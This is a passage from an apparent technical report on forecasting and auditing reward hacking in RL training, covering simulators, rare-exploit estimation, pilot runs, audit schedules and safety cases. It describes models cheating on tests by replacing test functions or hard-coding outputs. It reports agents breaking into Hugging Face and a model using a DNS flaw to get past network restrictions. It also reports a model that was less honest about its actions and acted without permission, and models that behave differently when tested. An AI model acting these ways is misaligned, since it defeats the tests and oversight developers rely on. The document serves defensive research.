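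Extending a line through the log odds would predict the onset correctly if the developer knew the rates exactly. But at 256 rollouts per step, the pilot would contain only about 16 examples of the exploit. That is enough to estimate the growth rate at 1% per step with a standard error of about 0.5 percentage points. An estimate one standard error too high would put onset near step 670, and an estimate one standard error too low would put it near step 1,620. If the exploit were 100 times rarer, the pilot would probably contain no examples, so the developer could not fit a line.

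Extrapolating the curve can also predict the wrong direction. In *From Rebound to Remedy*, cheating that failed the tests died away before cheating that passed them took over, so an early forecast would have predicted less cheating. Some other signals come too late to help much. The variance of the reward peaks when about half of rollouts already use the exploit, and the combined skill score that Beigi and colleagues measured gave only about 40 steps of warning.

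### Simulating a run before it starts

Deng and colleagues, at Google Research and the University of Illinois, tried to forecast onset before the main run begins. Their simulator, SimHack, leaves out the model's weights entirely. For each training task it stores three probabilities: that a rollout solves the task correctly, that it cheats, and that it does something else. At each simulated step it draws random outcomes for the tasks in the batch, then uses them to update the probabilities for every task in the set. In simplified form, the update is

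new probabilities ∝ α × old probabilities + β,

where α and β depend on the outcomes just drawn, and the result is rescaled so that the three probabilities sum to one. The α term strengthens or weakens what the model already tends to do on a task. The β term adds new tendencies, including ones that come from other tasks.

The full version works with log odds. If Δ is the amount by which training has shifted the log odds of cheating on a task, relative to the "something else" outcome, each step changes Δ by

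ρ × (AΔ + b),

smoothed over recent steps. Here ρ follows the learning rate, and A and b come from the batch. Each rollout counts in proportion to its GRPO advantage. If A is zero and b is constant, the log odds rise by the same amount at every step, which is the constant-growth formula. SimHack adds chance, because growth depends on which outcomes the batch happens to contain, and it lets cheating on one task make cheating on others more likely.

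Deng and colleagues fit A and b to data from 325 training runs of Qwen3 models with 0.6 and 4 billion parameters. The runs used 33 recipes and took 19.3 million rollouts and about 9,000 hours of chip time. In 305 of them, the model could replace the test function, as in the experiments by Wong and colleagues. In the other 20, the prompt showed a few example tests and asked for the most minimal code, and the model could pass by writing the expected outputs into its program. They defined onset as the first step at which at least half the rollouts cheated, or the run's last step if that never happened.

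For the main test, they fitted SimHack to ten runs of the smaller model under one recipe and used it to forecast eight recipes for the larger model. They ran 100 simulations and ten real training runs of each recipe. For comparison, they used five of each recipe's ten real runs to predict the median onset of the other five, and averaged the errors over 100 random splits.

| Recipe for the 4-billion-parameter model | SimHack's error | Error when five real runs predict five others |
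|---|---|---|
| Lower learning rate | 0% | 0% |
| Random task order, version 1 | 13.3% | 16.9% |
| Random task order, version 2 | 13.8% | 27.9% |
| Tasks with most initial cheating first | 7.9% | 27.4% |
| Tasks with most initial cheating last | 18.1% | 44.5% |
| Easiest tasks first | 9.5% | 8.8% |
| 32 rollouts per task instead of 16 | 19.3% | 40.3% |
| 64 rollouts per task instead of 16 | 8.5% | 22.3% |
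| Average | 11.3% | 23.5% |

The first row probably contains zeros because hardly any real or simulated runs reached one half, so both medians equaled the length of the run. Without that row, the averages are 12.9% and 26.9%.

A simulator could predict a recipe's onset better than real runs of the same recipe because onset varies so much between runs. The median of five runs is a noisy target, and predicting it from five more runs adds the same amount of noise again. Predicting the recipe's true median would avoid this added noise and, if the noise is roughly symmetric, would be off by about 17%. SimHack's error was even smaller, so it was probably somewhat lucky on these eight recipes.

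SimHack also ranked the recipes from early to late onset more accurately than the five real runs did, with a rank correlation of 0.85 against 0.67. It was only slightly better at predicting the step by which a fifth of the runs would have started cheating, which matters more to a cautious developer. On a measure that penalises late forecasts more than early ones, SimHack scored 0.079 and the real runs 0.083 (lower is better).

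These results don't show that a short run can forecast a longer one, because the reference runs saved compute by using a smaller model, not by stopping early. Runs of the smaller model averaged about 240 steps and runs of the larger one about 190. SimHack also can only be fitted to reference runs in which cheating spreads. Deng and colleagues did not test whether a simulator fitted to a few hundred steps could forecast an onset at step 3,000, by which time the model might have saturated many tasks or learned new skills.

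The ten reference runs took about 133 chip-hours, less than three runs of the larger model at 49 each. That figure excludes measuring the starting probabilities, for which Deng and colleagues collected 1,024 rollouts on each of 992 tasks. This is about a million rollouts, 20 times as many as a typical run of the larger model generates, although sampling takes less compute than training. If an exploit didn't appear in the sample for a task, they gave it a small positive probability, so the forecast for a very rare exploit depends partly on that choice.

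### Recipes that bring onset forward or push it back

The starting model's hack rate did not determine when the exploit took over. The same starting model reached a hack rate of one half at very different steps under different training recipes, so a developer who measures only the starting rate would miss the effect of the recipe.

Onset came earlier with more rollouts per task, and starting with the easiest tasks led to an earlier onset than many other orderings. Deng and colleagues suggest that this order leaves the hard tasks together at the end, where correct solutions are too rare to compete with cheating. Their explanation fits what Wong and colleagues found when they trained on hard and easy problems separately.

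Deng and colleagues then used SimHack to choose better task orderings. They simulated a set of candidates, picked four hand-designed ones with late predicted onsets, and trained real models on them. They also trained models on four comparison orderings: random, easiest tasks first, and the tasks with the most initial cheating first or last. Onset came 96.6% later on average with the chosen orderings than with the comparison orderings, and the models solved 4.7% more problems honestly before onset (a relative increase). Across all eight orderings, simulated and real onsets had a rank correlation of 0.79.

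That nearly doubles the time before cheating takes over, but in runs of about 200 steps it probably adds no more than 100 steps. A good ordering would help a developer who plans to stop at step 150, but it is much less clear that it would help one who plans to train for 5,000 steps, since the exploit still earns reward.

The simulator can also show which tasks help cheating spread. In the environment with visible example tests, ordinary wrong programs that happened to pass the examples were fairly common and programs with hard-coded answers were much rarer, so counting false passes would have drawn attention to the ordinary mistakes. Yet the hard-coded programs came to dominate training. Deng and colleagues ranked the tasks by how much reinforcing a cheat on each one raised cheating on the others. A typical rollout from the top-ranked task returned stored answers for three grid sizes and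 zero for everything else.

### Estimating exploits too rare to sample

SimHack starts from measured hack rates, and measuring a rate of one in a million directly takes millions of rollouts. Importance sampling can reduce that number. The researcher samples from an altered model that often produces the unwanted behaviour, then weights each example by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one. If the altered model writes a particular cheat once in ten rollouts and the original would write it once in a million, each example counts as 1/100,000. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024) studied such methods by altering the inputs. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* used unsafe versions of the model, and matched direct measurements of harmful output with 10 to 20 times fewer samples.

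EleutherAI adapted the idea to reward hacking in a method it calls reasoning interpolation. It fine-tunes a copy of the model, the donor, on coding problems paired with cheating solutions, without any reasoning. The donor then writes its own reasoning before it answers, and that reasoning often leads towards an exploit. EleutherAI gives the opening words of this reasoning to the original model, lets it finish, and weights each successful exploit by how likely the original model was to begin that way.

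For the test, EleutherAI trained GPT-OSS 20B on cheating solutions and saved a series of checkpoints. EleutherAI also sampled each checkpoint directly to measure the actual rate of exploits of types that were not in the training data.

| Checkpoint | Exploit rate from direct sampling | Estimate from reasoning interpolation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.03% | 0.0000003% |
| 15 | 0.45% | 0.000005% |
| 44 | 6.6% | 1.2% |
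| 100 | 44% | 110% |

The estimates became roughly right only after exploits were common enough to count. Before that, they were too low by a factor of 100 to 100,000. In a run of 8 million rollouts, about the size of NVIDIA's first ProRL run, the estimate at checkpoint 1 implies that the exploits would almost certainly never appear, but the measured rate implies more than 2,000 examples even if training did not reinforce them.

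EleutherAI traced the error to accidental exploits early in training. At checkpoint 15, 62.5% of exploits followed reasoning that contained no word such as "cheat" or "bypass", compared with 16.7% at checkpoint 44. The model apparently stumbled into early exploits while trying to solve the problem, whereas the donor reasoned about exploiting it from the start. The method estimated the probability of a deliberate exploit and missed the accidental ones, which were more common early on.

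The trend in the estimates was more useful. For each type of exploit, EleutherAI fitted a line to the estimates from the first few checkpoints and used its slope to predict whether the exploit rate would later pass 10%. Ranking the cases by slope put all six that passed 10% above all ten that didn't. When Claude, rather than the donor, wrote the opening reasoning, the ranking was no better than chance.

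Eight of the ten negative cases, however, came from models that EleutherAI had trained on other material, so the method mostly had to tell a model trained to cheat from one that wasn't. Only two came from the cheating model, and a random ranking would put all six positives above both of them one time in 28. EleutherAI describes the task as unrealistically easy.

The experiment also used supervised fine-tuning instead of RL. EleutherAI had earlier found that RL was slow to produce cheating. Fine-tuning on cheating solutions pushes the model towards them at every step, so the probability of an exploit can rise from the beginning. In RL, the estimated probability of an exploit that hasn't yet appeared in a rollout could stay flat until shortly before its use rises rapidly.

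Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, got more accurate estimates by comparing two checkpoints. One of their models had been fine-tuned to compare secret passwords safely, without revealing anything through the time the comparison takes. It occasionally still wrote an ordinary equality test, which is a security flaw. To make this failure common, they reversed and exaggerated the effect of the fine-tuning. In symbols,

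log p(α) = log p(before) + α × [log p(before) − log p(after)] + a constant,

where p is the probability of each next token and the constant makes the probabilities sum to one. Setting α to −1 gives the fine-tuned model, 0 gives the model before fine-tuning, and larger values move further in the same direction.

At α = 4.5, the failure appeared in 124 of 1,024 rollouts. Reichherzer and colleagues calculated how quickly the probability of each of those 124 answers changes with α. The average of these rates of change is the slope of the logarithm of the failure rate. A single batch therefore gives both the failure rate at α = 4.5 and the slope, which they use to extrapolate in a straight line on a log scale to α = 0 and α = −1. Of 41 such estimates, 37 were within a factor of three of the directly measured rate. The method estimated failure rates as low as about one in 100,000 from around 1,000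 labelled rollouts.

That accuracy would help a developer decide whether an exploit is rare, but not predict when it will take over. An exploit whose odds grow by 1% per step becomes 2.7 times as common in 100 steps. If the estimates at two checkpoints 100 steps apart could each be off by a factor of three, the measured change could be anything from a threefold fall to a 24-fold rise. The checkpoints would have to be many hundreds of steps apart to show the growth clearly, unless their errors were similar and cancelled out. Reichherzer and colleagues also studied failures that training had made rarer, so their method would need a separate test on exploits that RL is making more common.

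### Extending the tail of a sample

The probability of an exploit can differ greatly between tasks, so a pilot on a sample of them may leave out the most exploitable ones. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, addressed a similar problem in chatbots, which may receive billions of queries after being tested on a few thousand. They measure the probability p, however small, that each test query produces an unwanted response, and convert it to a score, −ln(−ln p). The highest scores tend to rise in a straight line with the logarithm of the number of queries, so a line fitted to the ten highest gives a forecast for a much larger set.

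Suppose a pilot covers 1,000 tasks. The probability of cheating, p, is at least one in a million on the most exploitable 1% of tasks and at least one in 10,000 on the most exploitable 0.1%. Between those levels, −ln p falls by a third, from 13.8 to 9.2. If it falls by another third with each further tenfold increase in the number of tasks, p would be about 0.2% on the most exploitable of 10,000 tasks and about 1.7% on the most exploitable of 100,000. A full run on 100,000 tasks would then include a task where 13% of groups of eight attempts contain a cheat before any reinforcement, while the pilot would probably contain no cheating.

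Jones and colleagues used 900 queries to forecast how likely a model was to respond harmfully to the worst of 90,000. In tests on requests for dangerous information, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual probability. The researchers extrapolated by at most a factor of 1,000. The model did not change, and the smaller set of queries came from the same source as the larger one.

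RL breaks the first of those conditions because each training step changes the model and so moves the distribution, whereas a larger set of queries draws more examples from the same distribution. Even very regular growth in the odds of cheating would bend the line. Suppose training multiplies those odds by 20 on every task in the example, which takes 300 steps at 1% per step. A new forecast from the pilot's 1,000 tasks would then put the hack rate on the most exploitable of 100,000 tasks at 13%, but the real rate would be 25%. The original forecast from step 0 would still be 1.7%.

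Real models can have bent tails too. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, applied the method to user prompts marked as toxic and forecast how likely the model would be to begin its reply with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models they tested, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters. The paper identifies two causes of underestimates: a tail that curves upwards, and a rare kind of input that the small sample doesn't contain.

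Another test of the method used an RL agent that had to cross a grid without stepping on traps. Only about 0.15% of the layouts had many traps, so a sample of 96 layouts usually contained none of these, while a set of 1,920 contained about three. Further RL on the agent's ordinary reward reduced the squared error of the forecast 15-fold, which shows that a forecast's accuracy at one checkpoint can be a poor guide to its accuracy at a later one.

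Tail extrapolation is therefore better suited to estimating how many more exploits a larger task set contains than to predicting the effect of more training. A developer could repeat it at every checkpoint to follow the most exploitable tasks, but would need a probability of cheating for each task. That probability is easy to compute when the cheat is one fixed string, and Jones and colleagues used fixed outputs or keywords for most of their tests. When they sampled whole answers instead, they needed 100 to 500 per query. Measuring an exploit that takes many forms in a long coding session would require far more computation.

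### Exploits that nobody has labelled

Each of these forecasts concerns an exploit the researchers already knew about. SimHack needs a detector that labels rollouts as cheating, reasoning interpolation needs examples of cheating solutions, Reichherzer and colleagues need a judge that recognises the failure, and tail extrapolation needs a score for the behaviour on every task.

An unknown exploit can also distort the forecast for a known one. If a model in a reference run found a trick that the detector missed, SimHack would count those rollouts as "something else" even though they earned full reward. In the simulator, only correct and cheating rollouts directly influence other tasks, so the trick could spread through the real run without spreading in the simulation. EleutherAI raises a similar problem, that a precise estimate for one class of exploit could leave out a more probable class.

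Goodfire's *Discovering Undesired Rare Behaviors via Model Diff Amplification* offers a partial way round this. Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of AI models, compares the scores that two checkpoints give each possible next token and exaggerates the difference:

amplified score = later score + α × (later score − earlier score).

A person or a judge model can then read the amplified model's answers and look for anything unwelcome, without specifying an exploit beforehand.

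Goodfire tried this on a small open model, OLMo 2 1B, during RLVR. The finished model complied with a certain harmful request about once in 100 attempts. After 5% of the training it refused in all 50,000 attempts, and after 30% it complied once in 300. But when Goodfire amplified the change from the first 5% with α = 20, the model complied once in 25 attempts. That setting multiplies the change by 21, which would be 105% of the change over the full run if the scores moved in a straight line throughout training. The amplified model is therefore a rough approximation of the finished one.

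The guess overstated the final rate fourfold, and Goodfire warns that the method is for finding behaviours, not for measuring how common they are. The method also doesn't predict the training step at which a behaviour will appear. This result comes from one prompt and an offensive reply, not a reward exploit, and a developer in the middle of a run would have to choose which of thousands of tasks to amplify. If an exploit depends on a skill the model learns later, the early checkpoints may contain no change toward it. Too much amplification also makes the text incoherent, which is probably a bigger problem for a coding agent making hundreds of tool calls than for a fifty-word reply.

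## Designing pilot runs and checkpoint audits

Most ways of forecasting when an exploit will appear need examples of it, and a clean pilot provides none. A clean pilot does put an upper limit on how common the exploit was. If an exploit has rate p, the chance that n rollouts all avoid it is (1 − p)ⁿ. This chance falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, because ln 0.05 is about −3. A developer who finds no exploit in n rollouts can therefore say with 95% confidence that its rate was below about 3/n.

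If a pilot of 200,000 rollouts finds no cases of an exploit, the 95% upper bound on its rate is about one in 67,000. At that rate, a full run of 50 million rollouts could still contain about 750 cases, even if training never changed the model. If the developer's detector catches only half of all cases, the figure doubles to 1,500. Similarly, if a pilot finds no faulty checker among 1,000 tasks, there could still be about 300 in a pool of 100,000, however many rollouts the pilot collects on each task.

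Because training changes the model, it is more useful to ask how soon after a clean pilot an exploit could take over. Suppose a pilot of 200 steps, with 1,000 rollouts per step, found no exploit. If the odds of the exploit grew by 1% per step, its rate at the end of the pilot could be as high as one in 29,000, and from that rate it would reach half of rollouts about 1,030 steps later. If the odds grew by 26% per step, as they did for the more common words in Prime Intellect's experiment, the exploit could reach half of rollouts only 32 steps after the pilot ended.

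A developer can measure an exploit's growth rate by planting a known loophole in a throwaway copy of the run, with the same learning rate, optimiser and number of rollouts per task. The developer can also use the planted loophole to measure what share of cases the detector catches.

### Running past saturation

A pilot with a fixed number of steps may stop while the model is still improving at honest work. In Countdown-Code and in the train puzzles, cheating spread as honest performance levelled off. A better stopping rule is to continue until the rollouts within most groups receive the same score, and then for as long as a rare exploit would need to become common. An exploit that starts at one in 10,000 rollouts and grows 1% per step needs about 920 steps.

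The evidence that saturation itself speeds up an exploit is weak, so the rule is worth following mainly because it also makes the pilot longer.

A pilot run can take a lot of compute. In the run by Chen and colleagues, the model still failed at least two of eight attempts on more than a third of the training problems after 20 epochs. With 17,000 tasks and 512 per step, 20 epochs take about 660 steps. A sample of 1,000 tasks would reach 20 epochs in 40 steps, but an exploit would have had only 40 updates to grow, so the developer should still run the full 1,000 steps or so. The sample should include tasks from every type of environment, since a fault in shared test software can affect any task that uses it.

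### Tasks that nobody can solve

Some of the pilot's tasks should be impossible. A developer can make one by adding two tests to a coding task that require different outputs for the same input. Any rollout that passes has cheated, so these tasks need no second checker.

They should also bring exploits out sooner, as hard problems did in the experiments by Wong and colleagues and by Lyu and colleagues.

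A pilot run that includes impossible tasks trains its model to cheat, so the developer has to throw that model away. Impossible tasks don't belong in the main run. Anthropic found that environments which allow cheating, or which a model can solve only by cheating, contribute disproportionately to misaligned behaviour. It asks outside evaluators to confirm that each of their challenges has a solution.

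Developers can test checkpoints of the main run on impossible tasks without updating the weights. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a simulated test built from the hardest tasks in ExploitGym, the security benchmark that OpenAI's agents were attempting when they broke into Hugging Face. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to attack the surrounding systems in 56% of the tests, and Astra never did. Zero attempts in 100 tests would still be compatible with a true rate of 3%.

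Models may also recognise such tests. According to OpenAI's *How we measure alignment*, models that often reason about being graded respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. Models that did better in the tests also tended to do better in real use, so these tests are more reliable for comparing two checkpoints than for estimating a hack rate.

### More rollouts per task and repeated runs

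If an exploit appears in 1% of rollouts on a hopeless task, a group of eight rollouts has about an 8% chance of containing at least one exploit, and a group of 64 has about a 47% chance. Deng and colleagues confirmed that exploits take hold earlier with larger groups. A pilot with large groups is therefore a good stress test, but it poorly predicts when exploits will take hold in the main run, which will probably use smaller groups. With 1,000 rollouts per step, groups of 64 also cover only about 16 tasks per step, compared with 125 for groups of eight.

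Repeated pilots matter because the same recipe can produce a clean run once and a run full of cheating the next time. If three pilots with different random seeds all stay clean, up to 63% of such runs could still end in cheating, at 95% confidence. Ten clean pilots lower that limit to 26%, and 29 clean pilots lower it to just under 10%. Ten pilots are practical for a model of four billion parameters, where one run takes about 49 chip-hours, but probably not for a frontier model. A simulator like SimHack could replace some of the pilots, but only after the developer has seen cheating spread in a few real runs.

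### Pilots that branch off the main run

A pilot that starts from the initial model can't reveal an exploit that needs skills the model will learn during the main run. To catch these exploits, developers can periodically copy the main run's latest checkpoint, train the copy briefly on hard and impossible tasks, and then discard it.

The best evidence for testing branches from checkpoints comes from Beigi and colleagues. Their model originally took 164 steps to reach sustained cheating, but only 22 to go back to it once the faulty tests returned. A branch run on the faulty tests just before then would have exposed the danger almost at once, while the model's behaviour under the corrected tests looked nearly clean. The number of steps a branch needs before it cheats in, say, 10% of rollouts could therefore serve as a measurement. If it falls from one branch to the next, the model is getting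 closer to cheating even if the main run shows none. Nobody appears to have tested this on a model that had never cheated.

Four branches of 200 steps each, with 1,000 rollouts per step, would add 800,000 rollouts to a run of 50 million. The developer can't run these branches before the main run begins, so the results can help the developer stop a bad run early but not decide whether to start it.

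### Checkers and tasks kept out of training

At each audit, the developer can rescore saved rollouts with a stricter checker and test the model on new tasks. Rescoring takes little compute because the rollouts already exist. If the stricter checker rejects none of 1,000 randomly sampled accepted answers, then with 95% confidence at most about 0.3% of accepted answers are false passes that it can detect. In practice it will also reject some correct answers, so the change in its rejection rate between checkpoints is more informative than the rate itself.

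Writing new tasks takes extra work, and small sets of them give noisy results. On 1,000 tasks with one attempt each, a score near 50% has a standard error of about 1.6 points. Two checkpoints tested on separate sets of that size would need to differ by more than about four points for the gap to be good evidence of a real difference.

The stricter checker must stay out of the reward, or the model will learn to satisfy that checker too. Deng and colleagues warn that adding a monitor to the reward can teach a model to disguise its cheating. Anthropic added a classifier for escape attempts to its riskier RL environments and modified the classifier to avoid rewarding evasion.

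### An audit schedule

How often to audit depends on how fast an exploit could grow. In Prime Intellect's experiment, "silver" took off in 20 steps, about as fast as any published exploit. Exploits grew more slowly in the runs by Wong and colleagues, where their odds rose by about 8% per step.

Suppose a developer wants to catch an exploit before it reaches 5% of rollouts. An audit of m rollouts has a 95% chance of including at least one example if the exploit's rate is 3/m. The table gives the number of steps the exploit takes to grow from 3/m to 5%, which is the longest safe gap between audits.

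| Rollouts read per audit | Rate the audit would catch | Gap if odds grow 1% per step | Gap at 8% per step | Gap at 26% per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 165 | 21 | 7 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 396 | 50 | 17 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 627 | 78 | 27 |

When an exploit spreads quickly, reading ten times as many rollouts per audit gives only ten more steps in which to catch it, so frequent audits are more useful than large ones.

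Suppose a run has 5,000 steps, with 10,000 rollouts per step, and each step takes 20 minutes. At each audit, the developer reads 3,000 rollouts from the latest step. If the developer plans for the fastest growth in the table, at most 17 steps can pass between the start of one audit and action on the next. Those 17 steps include the time needed to respond. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says the company aims to send an alert within 30 minutes of its monitoring system surfacing a problem. For the most serious alerts, staff then have 30 minutes to establish that the alarm is false before they are expected to pause the activity. Allowing the same hour for a response uses three steps, so the developer would need to audit every 14 steps.

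The schedule comes to 357 audits over the run, covering about 1.07 million rollouts, or 2% of the total. OpenAI estimates that its monitoring uses about 20% as much compute as generating the monitored output. At that rate, the audits would add about 0.4% to the compute used to generate rollouts.

False alarms add more work. If the detector wrongly flags 1% of honest rollouts, each audit produces about 30 false flags, while an exploit at 0.1% adds only three real ones. A developer who watched only the total would not reliably notice the exploit until it reached about 0.7%, nine steps before it reached 5%. Responding takes three of those steps, so audits would have to run every six steps, which more than doubles their number. A second, stricter check of each flag would allow the longer gap between audits again. Doing that check by hand, at five minutes per flag, would take about 900 hours over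 the 357 audits, and Anthropic's reviewers fell behind on a similar task.

Detectors find only the exploits they were designed to find, so each audit should include some open-ended reading of rollouts. However, a person who reads 50 rollouts can rely on finding only exploits that appear in at least about 6% of rollouts. Amplifying the difference between two checkpoints, as Goodfire did, could make this reading more productive.

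### How far back to keep checkpoints

When an audit finds an exploit at 0.1%, the developer will want to return to a checkpoint where it was rare, perhaps one in a million. That checkpoint is 30 steps back if the odds grew by 26% per step, 86 steps back at 8%, and 690 steps back at 1%. A slow-growing exploit is easier to catch in time, but undoing it discards more training. At 1% growth, the developer loses 14% of the run.

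The developer in this example could save a checkpoint at every audit and keep the latest eight, plus one for every 100 steps since the start. To allow training to resume, a checkpoint must include the optimiser's two running averages for each weight as well as the weight itself. At four bytes per number, a model with a trillion parameters needs 12 terabytes per checkpoint, or about 700 for all 58. All the run's rollouts would take up only about two terabytes if they averaged 10,000 tokens. Once someone identifies an exploit, they can search the saved rollouts for its first appearance and choose a checkpoint from before it. Anthropic instead had to judge how far back to take Claude Mythos Preview based on when the behaviour became noticeable.

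### OpenAI's paused run

OpenAI put a large run on hold in the summer of 2026 and tested at a smaller scale first. After the attack on Hugging Face, it paused RL for two weeks on the models it planned to release. On 18 August it announced that its largest planned RL run was still on hold while it did smaller-scale training and evaluations to assess the model's behaviour, check its safeguards and gather more evidence of alignment. A few days after 28 August, OpenAI reported that it had restarted the run on that date, after putting new safety and security requirements in place. It was still holding back some smaller experimental runs.

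Neither account gives the number of steps or rollouts in the smaller runs, the checkpoint they started from, or a hack rate. Ten days passed between the announcement and the restart, enough time for 720 consecutive steps at 20 minutes each. An exploit that began in one in 10,000 rollouts and grew by 1% per step would have reached about 12% of rollouts by then, which would be hard to miss. One that began in one in ten million would have reached about one in 7,500, so OpenAI would have needed an automatic scan to notice it. Neither calculation covers an exploit that depends on skills the model had yet to learn in the large run.

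Smaller runs are better at testing safeguards, because a leaking sandbox or an alarm that fails to sound can show up within a few steps. But even these tests had limits. On 20 September, a research model in training used a flaw in the settings for DNS, the system that looks up internet addresses, to get past OpenAI's network restrictions. The company stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. The article doesn't connect that model with the run that restarted in August.

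A clean result for one model is also weak evidence about the next. Later in September OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which was less honest than GPT-6 Astra about what it had done and more inclined to act without permission. The company hoped to run more RL on the same base model, according to a Wall Street Journal interview quoted in thezvi's newsletter post *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*.

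### Safety cases for training

On 29 September OpenAI proposed that developers work towards a safety case for RL training. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular purpose. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the practice to safety-critical industries, and OpenAI named aviation and nuclear power as examples. OpenAI called safety cases for AI an "aspirational north star" because each new level of capability can bring behaviour that nobody predicted.

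OpenAI's proposal includes many elements of a good pilot. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that OpenAI wants people and AI agents to review training data, and wants developers to track whether models recognise tests, with thresholds that block a run. The proposal also suggests attacking the sandboxes with checkpoints from frontier runs, and storing transcripts where nobody can alter them. thezvi's outline adds analysis of earlier runs, worst-case stress tests and the ability to pause and roll back. Before a run, staff would write a pre-mortem, in which they imagine that the run has gone wrong and explain why. The research lead, the head of safety and the chief scientist would each have to approve it.

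Neither account mentions a minimum length for pilots or a maximum gap between audits. A safety case for a long run would need both, because its central claim would be something like "no exploit can pass 5% of rollouts before we notice". The developer could support that claim with a measured growth rate, a detector tested on planted loopholes, and an audit interval short enough for that growth rate and detector. The claim would still cover only exploits that the detector can recognise.

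thezvi doubts that the whole list would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. He would also count an attempt as an incident even when a safeguard blocks it or the model gives up. That change would help with late exploits in particular, because failed attempts can show up long before one succeeds.

By November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reported that the company had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model could move from one stage to the next. OpenAI now also tracks flags for misaligned behaviour across training steps and uses them to help decide whether to continue or change a run.

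Outsiders have begun to audit checkpoints too. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by thezvi, describes agreements that OpenAI signed with four organisations on 16 November. Apollo Research will spend four months examining, among other things, whether training rewarded models for working against their developers. It will have access to selected checkpoints, training data and records of changes made during training. OpenAI chooses what to provide and can ask for confidential details to be removed from the published reports, but it can't ask for a finding to be removed simply because it is unfavourable.

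### Cost

For the 50-million-rollout run, the elements add up as follows.

| Element | Size | Approximate cost, as a share of the main run's sampling |
|---|---|---|
| Three pilots with different seeds | 1,000 steps of 1,000 rollouts each | 6% |
| Four branches from later checkpoints | 200 steps of 1,000 rollouts each | 1.6% |
| Audits of saved rollouts | 357 audits of 3,000 rollouts | 0.4% |

The total is about 8%, before the cost of writing tasks and checking flags. A developer may care more about the delay. Steps must run in sequence, so a pilot of 1,000 steps at 20 minutes each takes two weeks, however many chips are available. A rival that skips the pilot gains those two weeks. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that OpenAI cited the competitive disadvantage of its September pause when it called for common industry standards.

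Pilots could save time by finding faults that would otherwise force a rollback. In this example, undoing 690 steps loses 14% of the run, so a procedure that takes 8% saves time overall if it prevents such a rollback more than about four times in seven. Many runs may not need a rollback, and the reason to use pilots would then be to prevent the harm that an undetected exploit could do.

### Exploits that appear only at scale

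A developer could follow the whole procedure and still miss an exploit that appears only with the full set of tasks, the full-sized model or the last thousand steps of training. Branches cover only the skills the model has when they start. A pilot on a smaller model can miss exploits that the full-sized model would find, or turn up exploits that it would not.

Pilots let the developer measure how fast exploits grow under the recipe and test whether the detectors work. Those results remain useful even if the main run produces an exploit that no pilot contained, but audits during the main run have to catch that exploit. If it grows much faster than any in the pilots, an audit interval based on the pilots will be too long.

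### Fixing only what the pilot found

Repairs made after a pilot remove the exploits that pilots of that size are good at finding. A second pilot of the same size will then look cleaner, but the remaining exploits are the ones such pilots tend to miss. OpenAI had the same problem with its evaluations. Its *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes new kinds of failure that the evaluations missed and that appeared during limited internal use of a long-running model. OpenAI turned those failures into new evaluations, which can catch the same failures next time.

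Comparing two independent pilots gives a rough estimate of how many exploits neither one found. Ecologists estimate animal populations the same way, by marking the animals they catch and counting how many marked ones turn up in a second catch. Suppose one pilot finds 12 exploits and another finds 10, and eight appear in both. The estimated total is 12 × 10 / 8 = 15, of which the pilots found 14. If only two appeared in both, the estimate would be 60, of which they found 20. The pilots have to use different seeds and different samples of tasks, and the developer has to compare them before repairing any exploits.

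The method assumes that all exploits are equally easy to find. Rare and skill-gated exploits are harder, so the true total is probably higher than the estimate. Even a large overlap is therefore only weak reassurance, and a small one is a strong reason to keep looking before the long run starts.
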